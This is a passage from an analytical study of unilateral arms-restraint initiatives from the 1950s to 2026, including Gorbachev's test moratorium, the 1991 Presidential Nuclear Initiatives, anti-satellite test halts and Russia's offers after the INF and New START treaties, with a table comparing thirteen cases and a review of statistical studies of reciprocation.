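The political scientist Alan Collins makes the best case for the moratorium in *GRIT, Gorbachev, and the End of the Cold War* (1998). He argues that Soviet persistence in the face of American resistance "did begin to dismantle Western suspicion and distrust of Soviet motives". On this view, American officials could easily dismiss one announcement as a stunt, but had more trouble explaining away each further month in which the Soviet Union did not test and the United States did. When the United States did not reciprocate, Gorbachev also followed Osgood's advice by continuing the moratorium without enlarging it and looking for progress on other weapons.

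Richard Bitzinger asked in a 1994 article, *Gorbachev and GRIT, 1985–89*, whether arms control succeeded because of such unilateral actions or in spite of them. There are good reasons to suspect it succeeded in spite of them. The United States matched neither the missile freeze nor the test moratorium. The main agreement of the period, the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet medium-range missiles, came from negotiations in which Gorbachev accepted Reagan's "zero option" and extensive inspection.

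Gorbachev's campaign against testing may even have hindered progress toward the missile treaty. For much of 1986 he linked a second summit with Reagan to an agreement on a test ban and put off setting a date. In September he proposed the Reykjavik meeting without such an agreement. The two leaders failed to reach an agreement there, but their talks prepared the ground for the treaty.

The effects of the moratorium are hard to separate from those of the negotiations because Gorbachev was responsible for both. Relations had also begun to improve in the second half of 1984, before he took office. Raymond Garthoff credits Gorbachev's general determination to resume dialogue with laying the foundation for the later summits and the missile treaty. That supports Collins's view that Gorbachev reduced distrust, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from the moratorium.

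A third explanation is that Gorbachev sought restraint because Reagan's build-up had made the arms race too expensive for Moscow. Matlock wrote in August 1985 that Gorbachev's dilemma was whether he could increase military spending faster than usual without endangering an already precarious economy. Gorbachev denied in his August 1986 speech that weakness had dictated his proposals, but he would have had reason to deny it whether or not it was true.

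Economic pressure probably made restraint more attractive to Gorbachev, but it cannot explain the change in Soviet behaviour by itself. The American build-up was already under way in late 1983, when Soviet leaders broke off talks on medium-range missiles and suspended those on strategic arms. Gorbachev responded to much the same pressure by stopping tests. He had replaced experienced foreign policy officials with people closer to his own views, and he believed confrontation with the United States could be avoided.

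The moratorium probably made Gorbachev's later offers more believable, especially to allied governments and the American public. His acceptance of on-site measurement mattered more to the threshold treaties, because it answered an objection that the Reagan administration had raised since 1982. If he had accepted on-site measurement in 1985 and continued to test, the two countries might have ratified those treaties sooner.

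## Matching cuts by Moscow and Washington, 1988 to 1992

On 7 December 1988, Gorbachev told the United Nations General Assembly that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 men within two years, regardless of what NATO did. NATO governments welcomed the cut but did not match it. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush gave up more than 2,000 short-range nuclear weapons, also without conditions, and Gorbachev replied with similar cuts eight days later.

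### The troop cuts of 1988

Gorbachev promised to cut about a tenth of his soldiers and to remove 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery pieces and 800 combat aircraft from the European part of the Soviet Union and its allies' territory. Six tank divisions would leave East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary by 1991 and disband. Units trained for assault landings and river crossings would also leave.

Reagan had dismissed the 1985 test halt by saying that the Soviets had finished their tests, an objection nobody could make to the troop cuts. A government can end a test halt in a day, but it needs much longer to rebuild a disbanded division. Foreign journalists and satellites could also watch the tanks leave. Gorbachev's cuts included river-crossing equipment, which an army that only means to defend itself has little use for close to the front. Withdrawing it made a surprise attack harder and Soviet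 forces look more defensive, which by Jervis's reasoning should have eased the security dilemma.

Even so, the cuts left the Soviet side well ahead. By NATO's count the month before, the Soviet Union and its allies had about 51,500 tanks in Europe and NATO had about 16,400. Even after losing 10,000 tanks, the Soviet side would have about 2.5 for each of NATO's. NATO's foreign ministers therefore proposed negotiating equal ceilings. In May 1989 Bush suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union each station no more than 275,000 troops in Europe, which meant withdrawing about 30,000 Americans and 325,000 Soviets. The treaty on conventional forces that followed in November 1990 allowed each alliance to keep 20,000 tanks.

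This reciprocation was slow and lopsided, but it was more than Khrushchev got for his larger cuts in the 1950s. The withdrawals also prepared the way for the nuclear cuts. In November 1991, the CIA (1991) noted that they had already sharply reduced the number of Soviet tactical nuclear systems facing NATO.

### Bush's pledges and Gorbachev's reply

Tactical nuclear weapons are short-range weapons for use on or near a battlefield, such as artillery shells, mines and depth charges. Strategic weapons are long-range missiles and bombers that can reach the other side's homeland. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which Bush and Gorbachev signed in July 1991, limited only strategic weapons.

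On 27 September 1991, Bush announced on television what became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. He said the United States would carry out its measures whether or not the Soviet Union responded, and he listed the steps he hoped the Soviets would take.

| Field | Bush pledged | Bush asked for | Gorbachev announced on 5 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical weapons on land | Destroy all ground-launched weapons | The same | Destroy artillery shells, missile warheads and mines; store air-defence warheads and destroy some |
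| Tactical weapons at sea | Remove them from surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft; destroy many and store the rest | The same | Remove and store them; destroy some |
| Bombers | Take all strategic bombers off alert | No specific step | Take heavy bombers off alert and store their weapons |
| Long-range land missiles | Take those due for removal under START off alert | The same, and keep mobile missiles at their bases | Take 503 off alert; keep rail-mobile missiles at their bases |
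| New weapons | Cancel two mobile missile programmes and a short-range missile for bombers | Stop developing missiles with several warheads; modernise only one single-warhead type | Cancel a small mobile missile and a short-range missile for bombers; stop modernising rail-mobile missiles |
| Nuclear tests | No pledge | No request | Stop for one year |

Gorbachev also offered to reduce Soviet strategic forces to 5,000 warheads, instead of the 6,000 that START allowed, and proposed that both countries destroy all their naval tactical weapons. *Excerpt from the Anatoly S Chernyaev Diary* (Chernyaev, 1991) includes a paper that Gorbachev handed to Bush on 29 October. In it, the Soviet government claimed to be doing more than the United States and promised to cut its armed forces by another 700,000 over five years.

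Parts of Gorbachev's reply conceded less than they appeared to. According to the paper, the 503 missiles carried 1,154 warheads, but a CIA analysis reposted by The Black Vault, *Gorbachev's Response to the US Nuclear Initiative*, found that the Soviets had already deactivated some of them. Bush had also proposed an agreement to eliminate all land-based missiles with several warheads, which the Los Angeles Times (1991) described as the workhorse of the Soviet strategic arsenal. Gorbachev did not offer to give them up.

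The second round came in January 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. On 28 January Bush said that the United States would stop building B-2 bombers after the 20th, cancel the small single-warhead missile altogether, and make no more of its newest warheads for submarine missiles. The next day Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, stopped production of two types of heavy bomber and of existing types of long-range nuclear cruise missile. He also said that Russia would destroy a third of the naval weapons, half of the air-defence warheads, and half of the aircraft bombs and missiles in its remaining tactical arsenal.

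### The number of weapons

The American pledge on land weapons covered about 1,300 artillery shells and 850 Lance missile warheads, most of them in Europe. The navy finished bringing home roughly 500 more weapons by July 1992. The United States kept several hundred nuclear bombs at air bases in Europe, where some remain.

The Soviet figures are much less certain, because neither the Soviet Union nor Russia has published the size of its tactical arsenal. Outside estimates for 1991 range from about 15,000 warheads to more than 20,000. The CIA calculated that if Gorbachev carried out his pledges, the Soviets would destroy more than half of their stock and put enough of the rest into central storage to bring the total to almost 75%. By May 1992 Russia had collected the tactical warheads from all the other former Soviet republics.

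On these figures, the Soviet side promised to destroy several times as many weapons as the American side. If the American government had insisted on equal numbers, it would have secured much smaller Soviet cuts.

### Why the reply came in eight days

Bush acted mainly out of fear about who controlled the Soviet arsenal. In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials had detained Gorbachev in Crimea and tried to seize power. The coup collapsed after three days, but while it lasted the country's civilian leaders lost control of its nuclear weapons. Thousands of nuclear artillery shells were scattered across the European half of the country. An American official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Acted to Help Gorbachev Control A-Arms* called them "a potential disaster waiting to happen".

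Gorbachev had reason to share this fear. Destroying artillery shells and short-range missile warheads would remove most of the tactical warheads in the non-Russian republics, several of which were leaving the union. The CIA concluded from the speed and content of his reply that Soviet officials gave nuclear security a high priority, but Bidgood and Revill consider it unclear whether such worries influenced the reply.

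There is better evidence that the need to save money drove the cuts. According to Bidgood and Revill, many senior Soviet officials doubted that the American offer was genuine, and Gorbachev's advisers had to persuade them. The Soviet economy was in deep crisis, and a Soviet official estimated that the measures of 5 October would save about 11 billion roubles. Bush faced a federal deficit of $200 billion and had asked his advisers whether they could do anything militarily "to save money".

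Neither side gave up much that its armed forces wanted. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a study by the American Joint Staff found nuclear artillery shells troublesome, expensive and largely obsolete, because conventional weapons had become so accurate. The US Navy was already interested in removing nuclear missiles from its surface ships. Soviet advisers considered scrapping all the nuclear bombers, but Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, the defence minister and a former air force officer, refused. Both countries had also largely finished modernising their strategic forces, which the United States had not done in 1985. Bidgood and Revill mention this difference but do not claim to know how much it mattered in 1991.

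Gorbachev had urged many of the same measures for years. Earlier in September, Shaposhnikov had proposed a ban on tactical nuclear weapons to James Baker, the American secretary of state. In effect Bush was accepting part of an old Soviet proposal, so Soviet leaders needed little new thinking to respond favourably.

Bush also announced his initiative more tactfully than Gorbachev had announced the test halt of 1985. The American chargé d'affaires in Moscow briefed Gorbachev in person on 27 September. Bush then telephoned at 9:22 a.m. Washington time to ask for Gorbachev's reaction, according to the White House's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* (1991). Gorbachev had already read Bush's letter and discussed it with his defence and foreign ministries. According to Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-1992*, Gorbachev was cautious but positive, and agreed that Bush could express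 public optimism about the Soviet response.

Bush gave only a few hours' notice, less than the day Gorbachev had given Reagan, so advance warning cannot explain why Gorbachev's announcement looked like propaganda and Bush's did not. By 1991 the two governments had much more reason to believe each other. They had destroyed their medium-range missiles under inspection, signed START, and jointly called for an arms embargo on Iraq after it invaded Kuwait. Agreements had come before unilateral steps, the order Horowitz had preferred to Osgood's.

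American and Soviet delegations met on 6 October, the day after Gorbachev's broadcast, to discuss how to carry out the parallel steps, according to the National Security Archive's *Record of the Main Content of Consultations* (1991). On the second day, according to the Archive's record of that meeting, the Americans complained that Gorbachev had not answered their offer of talks on the command and control of strategic weapons. Aleksei Obukhov, the Soviet negotiator, pointed to Gorbachev's offer to discuss the safe storage and transport of warheads.

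### The test halt and the American law of 1992

Bush had not mentioned nuclear tests, so Gorbachev's one-year halt was a new unilateral initiative. It required little sacrifice, because the Soviet Union had not tested since October 1990, and Kazakhstan's government, under pressure from a mass protest movement, had closed the main test site at Semipalatinsk in August 1991.

This time the United States followed. Bidgood and Revill cite the physicist Frank von Hippel, who credits Gorbachev's halt and Yeltsin's extension of it with prompting members of both parties in Congress to introduce a bill for a one-year moratorium. Congress passed a version that stopped tests for nine months, then allowed a small number, mainly to check the safety of warheads, and banned all tests after September 1996 unless another country tested. Bush objected to the restriction but signed it on 2 October 1992 because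 it was part of a large spending bill with money he wanted. The United States had carried out its last test nine days earlier and had not resumed testing when Bidgood and Revill wrote in 2026.

This time, something like the public pressure that Osgood relied on moved a reluctant president, which it had failed to do in 1986. By 1992 Congress was willing to write a halt into law and no longer had to worry that the Soviet Union might pull ahead. The Soviet halt gave supporters of a ban an argument and a deadline, but it would probably have achieved much less if the Soviet Union had still been a threat.

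### Restraint after the rivalry

The arms race may already have been over when Bush and Gorbachev made their cuts. By September 1991 Germany had reunited, the Soviet Union's military alliance had dissolved, and the Soviet economy was failing. According to the National Security Archive, American policy aimed to keep the Soviet Union together because officials feared a violent break-up like Yugoslavia's, but with nuclear weapons. If Washington wanted the Soviet Union to survive, the two were hardly still in an arms race. If so, Bush and Gorbachev were disposing of surplus weapons, and their success offers little guidance to rivals who still fear each other.

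The troop cuts seem to support the sceptics. In 1988, when the two alliances still faced each other across Germany, NATO responded to a large, visible Soviet sacrifice only by offering to negotiate. Three years later, with the rivalry nearly over, Gorbachev took eight days to answer an American step that required less sacrifice.

Restraint was one reason the rivalry between Moscow and Washington faded. Gorbachev removed much of what NATO had feared when he withdrew tank divisions from Central Europe and then let the communist governments there fall in 1989 without sending in troops. These unilateral steps contributed to the friendlier mood of 1991. But they took several years to work and greatly reduced Soviet power, so few governments would choose to repeat them.

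Distrust also remained on both sides in 1991. There were doubters in Moscow, and in Washington the secretary of defense, Dick Cheney, and his staff thought that tactical weapons based abroad were essential to reassure allies. Negotiators might have argued for years over objections like these. In *Just GRIT and Bear It* (2021), Bidgood puts Bush with Kennedy among the presidents who used GRIT to overcome images of the enemy. Bush did act first and without conditions, as GRIT prescribes, but against Osgood's advice he opened with one very large step, gave almost no notice, and told Gorbachev in detail what he wanted in return.

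### Promises without inspectors

The initiatives did not provide for inspections. The paper of October 1991 in Chernyaev's diary did include a timetable, under which the Soviets would finish destroying the naval weapons by 1995, the air-defence warheads by 1996, the mines by 1998, and the artillery shells and missile warheads by 2000. The first two dates presumably applied only to the share of those weapons that Gorbachev had promised to destroy. American officials could not directly check whether the Soviets met any of these dates. The CIA doubted from the start that Gorbachev could carry out everything he had promised, and expected the Soviets to ask for technical and perhaps financial help. Congress voted $400 million for such help before the end of 1991, and the programme that followed gave American experts some contact with the work.

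In April 2000 Igor Ivanov, the Russian foreign minister, reported that Russia had removed all tactical weapons from its ships and naval aircraft, and had destroyed a third of the naval warheads and half of the air-defence warheads and bombs. This matched Yeltsin's promises. Ivanov said Russia had almost finished destroying the ground forces' weapons, and Russian diplomats later explained that destroying the rest depended on funding.

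In October 2004 Stephen Rademaker, a US assistant secretary of state, expressed concern that Russia had not entirely kept its commitments, particularly on the ground forces. The Russian foreign ministry replied that it had carried out the initiatives almost completely, and that they were in any case goodwill gestures, not obligations. In 2018 the Trump administration's Nuclear Posture Review listed the initiatives among the commitments that Russia was violating. Russia has long argued that the United States should first bring home the nuclear bombs it keeps in Europe, since Russia had moved all its own tactical weapons back to its territory. That argument became harder to make in 2023, when President Vladimir Putin announced that he was stationing tactical weapons in Belarus.

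Russia probably destroyed most of what it had promised to destroy. Recent American estimates of its tactical arsenal range from 1,000 to 2,000 warheads, a small fraction of the Soviet stock. But outsiders cannot tell whether the remaining warheads include types that Russia promised to eliminate. The promises also did not stop either country from building new weapons. Russia has since fielded missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, and in December 2023 Congress ordered the navy to develop a nuclear cruise missile to replace the kind that Bush had taken off its submarines.

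A treaty with inspections would have prevented some of these disputes, but it would have required each country to let the other count warheads in storage, which they had never agreed to do. START had taken most of the 1980s to negotiate. The Soviet Union broke up less than twelve weeks after Gorbachev's reply, with tactical warheads still in several of its republics, so Bush could not have waited for a treaty.

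## Anti-satellite test halts and Russia's missile offers

Bush and Gorbachev matched each other's cuts when their rivalry was nearly over. Governments have also tried unilateral restraint when relations were worse, with anti-satellite weapons and with missiles that treaties no longer limited. The rival's leaders did not respond promptly to any of these steps. However, the rival's legislature responded to one of them, and another won support from dozens of countries outside the rivalry.

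### Andropov's halt and the vote in Congress

By the 1980s both superpowers used satellites to watch each other's missiles and to communicate with their forces. The Soviet Union had an anti-satellite weapon that entered orbit, approached its target and exploded. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT*, the Soviets had tested it at least 18 times. The United States was developing a small missile, launched from an F-15 fighter, that would destroy a satellite by hitting it, but had not yet tested the missile in space.

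On 18 August 1983 Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, told nine visiting Democratic senators that his country would not be the first to put an anti-satellite weapon into space. NZPA-Reuter's *Andropov’s space vow cautiously welcomed* quotes him as calling this "a unilateral moratorium on such launchings". Western military experts pointed out that the United States was planning to test its anti-satellite missile that month or the next.

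American officials had seen this pattern before. According to Reason's *Andropov's Orbiting Bombs*, the Carter administration offered a moratorium in 1978, before serious work on the F-15 missile began, but the Soviets did not respond and kept testing. In 1981 the Soviet foreign minister proposed a treaty banning all weapons in space. In a memorandum for the White House, *Gromyko Proposes Treaty on Space Weapon*, Stearman (1981) suspected that the space shuttle's first flight had prompted the proposal, and wrote that the Soviets "characteristically seek arms control agreements when they see us forging ahead". He may well have been right, but such timing does not prove bad faith, just as it did not in the case of Gorbachev's test halt.

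A halt to anti-satellite testing in 1983 would have left only the Soviet Union with a tested weapon. The Federation of American Scientists nevertheless urged Reagan to agree to a mutual halt in tests against objects in space. It argued that this would hold back the development of homing sensors, the most critical and least developed part of the technology.

Reagan refused, but Congress controlled the money, and in May 1984 the House of Representatives voted to bar the Pentagon from testing the missile in space. By 1985 the law allowed a test only after the president sent Congress a certification and waited 15 days. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that the Pentagon delayed the first test by at least a day because its lawyers found that the wait had not quite ended. On 13 September the missile destroyed an American research satellite. That December Congress banned further tests against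 objects in space, in a clause of a large spending bill. Peace Magazine called the result in effect a freeze that would last until Moscow dropped its own halt or Congress changed the law.

The Soviet Union kept to its halt after the September test. In April 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Make a ‘Star Wars’ Threat of Own*, the Soviet news agency Novosti was still threatening to end the halt if the Americans fired at a target in space, although they had already done so. To get around the ban, the Pentagon proposed aiming the missile at the heat of a star, a poor substitute for a satellite. It cancelled the programme in 1988.

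A legislature can therefore reciprocate when a president will not, as Congress did again with nuclear tests in 1992. Andropov chose his audience well, since opposition senators could vote against the weapon. His halt also let them argue that an American ban would not leave the United States restraining itself alone. But Congress took 28 months to pass the ban, and by then the Air Force had shown that the missile worked. Congress also could not negotiate with Moscow to turn the two halts into a treaty. A state that tries the same approach with a rival whose parliament does not control the budget can only try to persuade its leaders.

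### The American pledge of 2022

In November 2021 Russia destroyed Cosmos 1408, a defunct Soviet satellite, with a missile. Such tests scatter debris that can hit other spacecraft for decades. The Secure World Foundation's *Focus Issue* estimates that a Chinese test in 2007 produced more than 3,500 trackable pieces, and that over 2,500 of them were still in orbit 18 years later.

On 18 April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive direct-ascent tests, in which a missile fired from the ground, a ship or an aircraft destroys a satellite. The promise required little sacrifice. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) pointed out that the United States has an unusually strong interest in limiting debris because it relies so much on satellites, and that since the Cold War it had never announced a plan to field a dedicated weapon of this kind. The United States also kept its missile-defence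 interceptors, one of which it had used to destroy a satellite in 2008, and the promise still allows it to test against simulated targets.

Other countries followed quickly. Canada joined in May, and the numbers then grew:

| By | Countries that had joined the United States |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | 6 |
| End of 2022 | 9 |
| April 2023 | 12 |
| 2025 | 37 |

In December 2022 the UN General Assembly backed the commitment by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions, according to the Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral*. Russia and China voted against it. Only the United States, Russia (including the Soviet Union), China, and India have tested anti-satellite weapons against satellites, according to the Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022). Russia, China, and India have not joined the commitment, so all the countries that followed the United States had never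 conducted such a test.

Russia and China have argued since 2008 for a binding treaty against weapons in space, and they object that the American pledge restricts one kind of test while leaving states free to build, keep and use the weapons. The objection has some force, given the interceptors. It has more if the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Says No Dialogue With US on Strategic Stability* (2026) is accurate in reporting that the American secretary of the Air Force said in September 2026 that the United States had enough orbital weapons to protect its troops. But a narrow pledge would not have stopped Russia and China from seeking a wider treaty. Both had also carried out successful tests of their own, so they could not fairly repeat Reagan's 1985 complaint that the other side had already finished testing.

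Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, thinks US sponsorship was part of the problem. In an essay annexed to the study by Bidgood and Revill, he writes that a sensible measure now meets more opposition in Moscow and Beijing if Washington proposes it than if a third country does. He advises Washington to give up the credit and encourage partners, particularly in the Global South, to lead such proposals at the UN. This would make it easier for China to agree without appearing to give in. It would not address the complaint about interceptors, and Beijing might see the sponsoring country as an American proxy.

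Sarah Erickson, in the same annex, is more hopeful about the pledge. She notes that 54 companies in 17 countries have endorsed it and that Italy proposed in 2025 to consider making it legally binding. She also thinks its supporters have been less persistent than Russia. The American pledge has had one UN resolution, while Russia has brought its own initiative to the UN every year since 2014, a promise not to be the first to place weapons in space.

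The pledge has not visibly changed Russian or Chinese policy so far. It has built a norm among other states, which influences policy more slowly and less directly. Its supporters can now condemn the next destructive test as a breach of a standard that most of the UN accepts, and a government that wants their goodwill may decide not to test. Zhao cites China's missile launches as an encouraging precedent. China still refuses a formal agreement with the United States on notifying launches, but it now gives notice of some of them, after many countries promoted the practice for years.

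### Russia's moratorium on medium-range missiles

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. On 1 February 2019 the United States announced that it would withdraw, because it believed Russia's 9M729 cruise missile violated the treaty. The next day President Putin said Russia would not deploy missiles of the banned types in Europe or elsewhere until American ones appeared in the same region.

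The United States and its NATO allies saw the offer as empty because they believed Russia had already fielded the 9M729, so a promise not to deploy first came too late. If NATO had accepted, only Russia would have had such missiles, much as Gorbachev's missile freeze of April 1985 would have preserved a Soviet lead. Russia denied that the 9M729 could fly far enough to break the treaty, so the moratorium, as Putin first announced it, did not cover the missile in dispute. Russia had displayed the missile to foreign representatives in January 2019, but a static display could not show its range, and most NATO governments ignored the event.

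In October 2020, Putin improved the offer by proposing mutual inspections and saying that Russia had not deployed the disputed missile in its European regions. According to Dmitry Stefanovich, a Russian arms control analyst who also wrote for Bidgood and Revill's annex, Washington showed no interest in discussing the moratorium until early 2022. Washington could have learned something by asking for details. If inspectors had found the missile in European Russia, they would have shown that Putin's claim was false, and a Russian refusal to admit them would have been nearly as informative. Even an inspection that found no missiles would have given limited reassurance, because Russia could drive mobile launchers back from the east.

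Stefanovich argues that the moratorium still slowed the arms race in Europe somewhat. By his account, Russia deployed no such missiles on a meaningful scale between 2019 and mid-2025, although the United States was developing and testing them and temporarily deploying some. Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine in November 2024, but he considers that a test in battle rather than a deployment. Russia declared the moratorium over in August 2025 and deployed the Oreshnik in Belarus that December.

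Stefanovich concedes that Russia may have been unable to build enough missiles. The timing gives this some support, since the moratorium ended when Russia had a new missile nearly ready to deploy. In October 2025 Ukraine said that Russia had begun firing the 9M729 at it. If so, Russia had the disputed missile, as NATO claimed, but it also had more missiles it could have deployed before August 2025 than Stefanovich's sceptics assume. The moratorium probably delayed some deployments, but it did not persuade NATO that Russia was a security-seeker. It is hard to see how it could have while the two sides disagreed about whether Russia was already in breach.

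### Test halts in India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan each tested nuclear weapons in May 1998 and then declared a moratorium on further tests. Both moratoriums have lasted 28 years, through repeated crises and without a test ban treaty between the two countries.

Rabia Akhtar, who discusses the region in Bidgood and Revill's annex, does not think such steps necessarily lead to negotiations. Both countries have continued to modernise their nuclear and conventional forces, and neither trusts the other much more than before. She values the halts because they create "pockets of predictability" and gain time during tense periods. Each government knows that if it tests, the other probably will too, so both have a reason to wait even if neither trusts the other's intentions.

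The South Asian halts have failed by Osgood's standard, but a halt that only gains time can be useful even if it doesn't change the rival's mind or lead other states to follow. It prevents some tests or deployments while it lasts, and its further value depends on whether governments use the time to settle anything.

### The New START limits after the treaty

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Russia stopped admitting inspectors in 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023. It still promised to respect the numerical limits and to give notice of missile launches and exercises, according to Kommersant's *Гатилов*.

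On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired, if the United States did the same. The offer was conditional, like Kennedy's pledge on atmospheric tests. President Trump called it a "good idea" in October but gave no formal answer. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. According to the Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions*, Trump called the treaty "badly negotiated" and said it was "being grossly violated".

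Washington had two serious reasons to decline. Without inspectors, it could not check how many warheads each Russian missile carried. It also wanted limits on China, which has more than 600 warheads and is building more, but a renewed ceiling would have applied only to Russia and the United States. China says those two countries, which have more than 5,000 warheads each, must make deep cuts first.

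It is unclear what the two governments agreed in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. According to Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026), Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov was saying by July that Washington had refused to observe the limits voluntarily and had chosen an arms race.

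The six months ended in August without a new agreement. Kommersant's *Россия соблюдает условия ДСНВ даже полгода спустя истечения срока действия ДСНВ* reported that Russia was still prepared to stay within the limits if the United States did, but that the two governments were not discussing the subject. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, knew of no American breach, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026).

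Outside estimates cannot settle whether Russia is complying. Hans Kristensen and colleagues, in an estimate translated in Topwar.ru's *Российский ядерный арсенал в 2026 году*, put Russia's deployed strategic warheads at about 1,796 in March 2026. That total exceeds the treaty limit but isn't directly comparable to it, because it includes some 200 weapons at bomber bases, and the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry. Without those weapons, the total is about 1,596, which is too close to the limit for this kind of estimate to prove either compliance or a breach.

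Putin said on 1 October that Russia was ready to return to talks on strategic arms. Vedomosti reported on 20 October that Moscow had received no answer to its proposals. On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. The American and Russian arsenals may still be at or near the old limits, but no treaty requires this and no inspectors check it. The year Putin offered ends on 5 February 2027.

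## When unilateral steps were answered: comparing the cases

In eight of the thirteen cases below, the rival answered a unilateral step at least in part. The ratings of how much the initiator gave up at the time are rough judgements.

| Step | Cost to the initiator | Could the rival check it? | Weapons programmes | Rival's response | Delay | Hidden cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet troop cuts, 1953–61 | High | No inspectors | Both adding missiles | None | – | None known |
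| Soviet test halt, 1958 | Moderate | Yes, except small underground tests | United States ahead | United States and Britain halt too | 7 months | Secret preparations to resume |
| American pledge on atmospheric tests, 1963 | Low | Yes | Both had just finished a large series | Pause in testing, then a treaty | Days to weeks | None known |
| American delay of missile defences, 1967 | Low | Yes, by satellite | Soviet system going up, American one not | Work stops at one site; talks | About a year | None known before the 1972 treaty |
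| American renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | Low | Destruction yes, secret work no | American weapons proven, Soviet work stagnating | Treaty | 29 months | Huge Soviet programme |
| Soviet anti-satellite test halt, 1983 | Low | Yes | Soviet weapon tested, American one not | Congress bans American tests | 28 months | None known |
| Soviet test halt, 1985 | Low, then rising | Yes, except small tests | Soviet programme slowing, American one at its height | No halt; talks between experts | 11 months to the talks | None known |
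| Soviet troop cuts, 1988 | High | Yes | Soviet side far ahead in tanks | NATO proposes lower ceilings | 5 months to Bush's offer, 23 to a treaty | None known |
| American tactical nuclear cuts, 1991 | Low | In part | Both nearly finished modernising | Similar cuts | 8 days | Disputed |
| Soviet test halt, 1991 | Low | Yes, except small tests | Both nearly finished modernising | Congress halts American tests | 12 months | None confirmed |
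| Russian moratorium on medium-range missiles, 2019 | Disputed | Russia offered inspections; none took place | Russia ahead, by NATO's account | None | – | Alleged |
| American anti-satellite pledge, 2022 | Low | Yes | Russia, China and the United States had all tested | None from Russia or China | – | None known |
| Russian offer to keep the New START limits, 2025 | Low | No inspectors | Both modernising | No formal acceptance | – | Unknown |

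In 1967, President Johnson wrote to Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, that he was under pressure to build missile defences because the Soviet Union was building them. He suggested mutual restraint and talks, and told Congress that the American system should wait. According to Bunn and Holloway, American satellites showed in 1968 that work had stopped at a new site in Moscow that was two-thirds complete. The two countries limited missile defences by treaty in 1972.

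### Studies of many cases

The most ambitious statistical work on the subject is Goldstein and Freeman's *Three-Way Street* (1990), which examined how the United States, the Soviet Union and China treated one another between 1948 and 1989. In this kind of study, researchers score each reported act from hostile to friendly and total the scores for each period. They then test whether one country's past conduct helps to predict another's, after accounting for the second country's own past conduct. Goldstein and Freeman found that cooperative initiatives drew cooperation, and that relations improved in a pattern of "two steps forward, one step back".

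Bunn and Holloway conclude from quantitative studies that GRIT has been much more effective than tit-for-tat. A single friendly act, made without asking for a response, seems too weak to overcome bureaucratic inertia in the rival government.

An invented example shows why repetition would help. Suppose Sudria's friendliness score each month equals 0.7 times its score the month before, plus 0.2 times Norland's. If Norland makes one gesture worth 10 points, Sudria's score rises to 2, then falls to 1.4 and 1.0. If Norland repeats the gesture every month, Sudria's score climbs to 2, 3.4 and 4.4, and levels off near 6.7. If Sudria needs a score of 4 to change a policy, the repeated gesture succeeds in the third month, while the single gesture is never enough.

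Scores built from reported acts miss whatever governments hide, including the Soviet biological weapons programme. They also measure general friendliness, and a rival can become much friendlier without giving up any weapons.

Rose's *U.S. unilateral arms control initiatives* (1988) compared cases in more depth, studying six American attempts to draw Soviet restraint, including both successes and failures. Rose tested whether the outcome depended on the bargaining, on what Moscow stood to gain or lose by reciprocating, and on conditions inside and outside the Soviet Union. The title of Rose's later article, *Single-Shot, Conditional Unilateral Arms Control Initiatives* (1992), describes the kind of step at issue. Lessons from single conditional offers apply better to Kennedy's test pledge than to the long series of steps Osgood had in mind.

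Steve Weber's 1991 book compared strategies over missile defences, missiles with several warheads, and anti-satellite weapons. Moscow and Washington limited missile defences but still deployed missiles with several warheads, and they held back from anti-satellite tests for some years. Because the rivals were the same in all three cases, general distrust between them cannot by itself explain the different results.

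George Downs, David Rocke and Randolph Siverson published an article on cooperation in arms races in 1985, and Downs and Rocke followed it with a book in 1990. According to Bunn and Holloway's account of the book, uncertainty about how a rival would respond seems to have deterred governments from taking a first step, especially when officials wanted quick results. The record therefore probably contains few attempts by governments that expected their rival not to reciprocate.

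Bidgood and Revill compared the 1969, 1985 and 1991 cases in their 2026 study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). For each, they examined relations between the rivals, domestic politics, the state of weapons development and how leaders announced the step. They advise a state that wants its rival to reciprocate to act when both sides are at similar stages of modernisation, to make the step costly and hard to reverse, and to build on recent agreements. They offer these as hypotheses, since three cases cannot establish a general rule. The wider set of cases supports some of these hypotheses better than others.

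### Who would be left behind

Similar stages of modernisation did help in 1963 and 1991, but the thirteen cases suggest a more exact condition: matching the step must not leave the rival behind. In 1983, 1985 and 2019, the rival's leaders believed that the initiator had already tested or fielded what it needed and that they had not, and each time they refused to match the step.

Being ahead did not stop a state from answering the other side's restraint. Eisenhower matched the Soviet test halt in 1958, when his advisers expected an American lead. The Soviet Union slowed its missile defence programme in 1968, when the United States had no defences in place.

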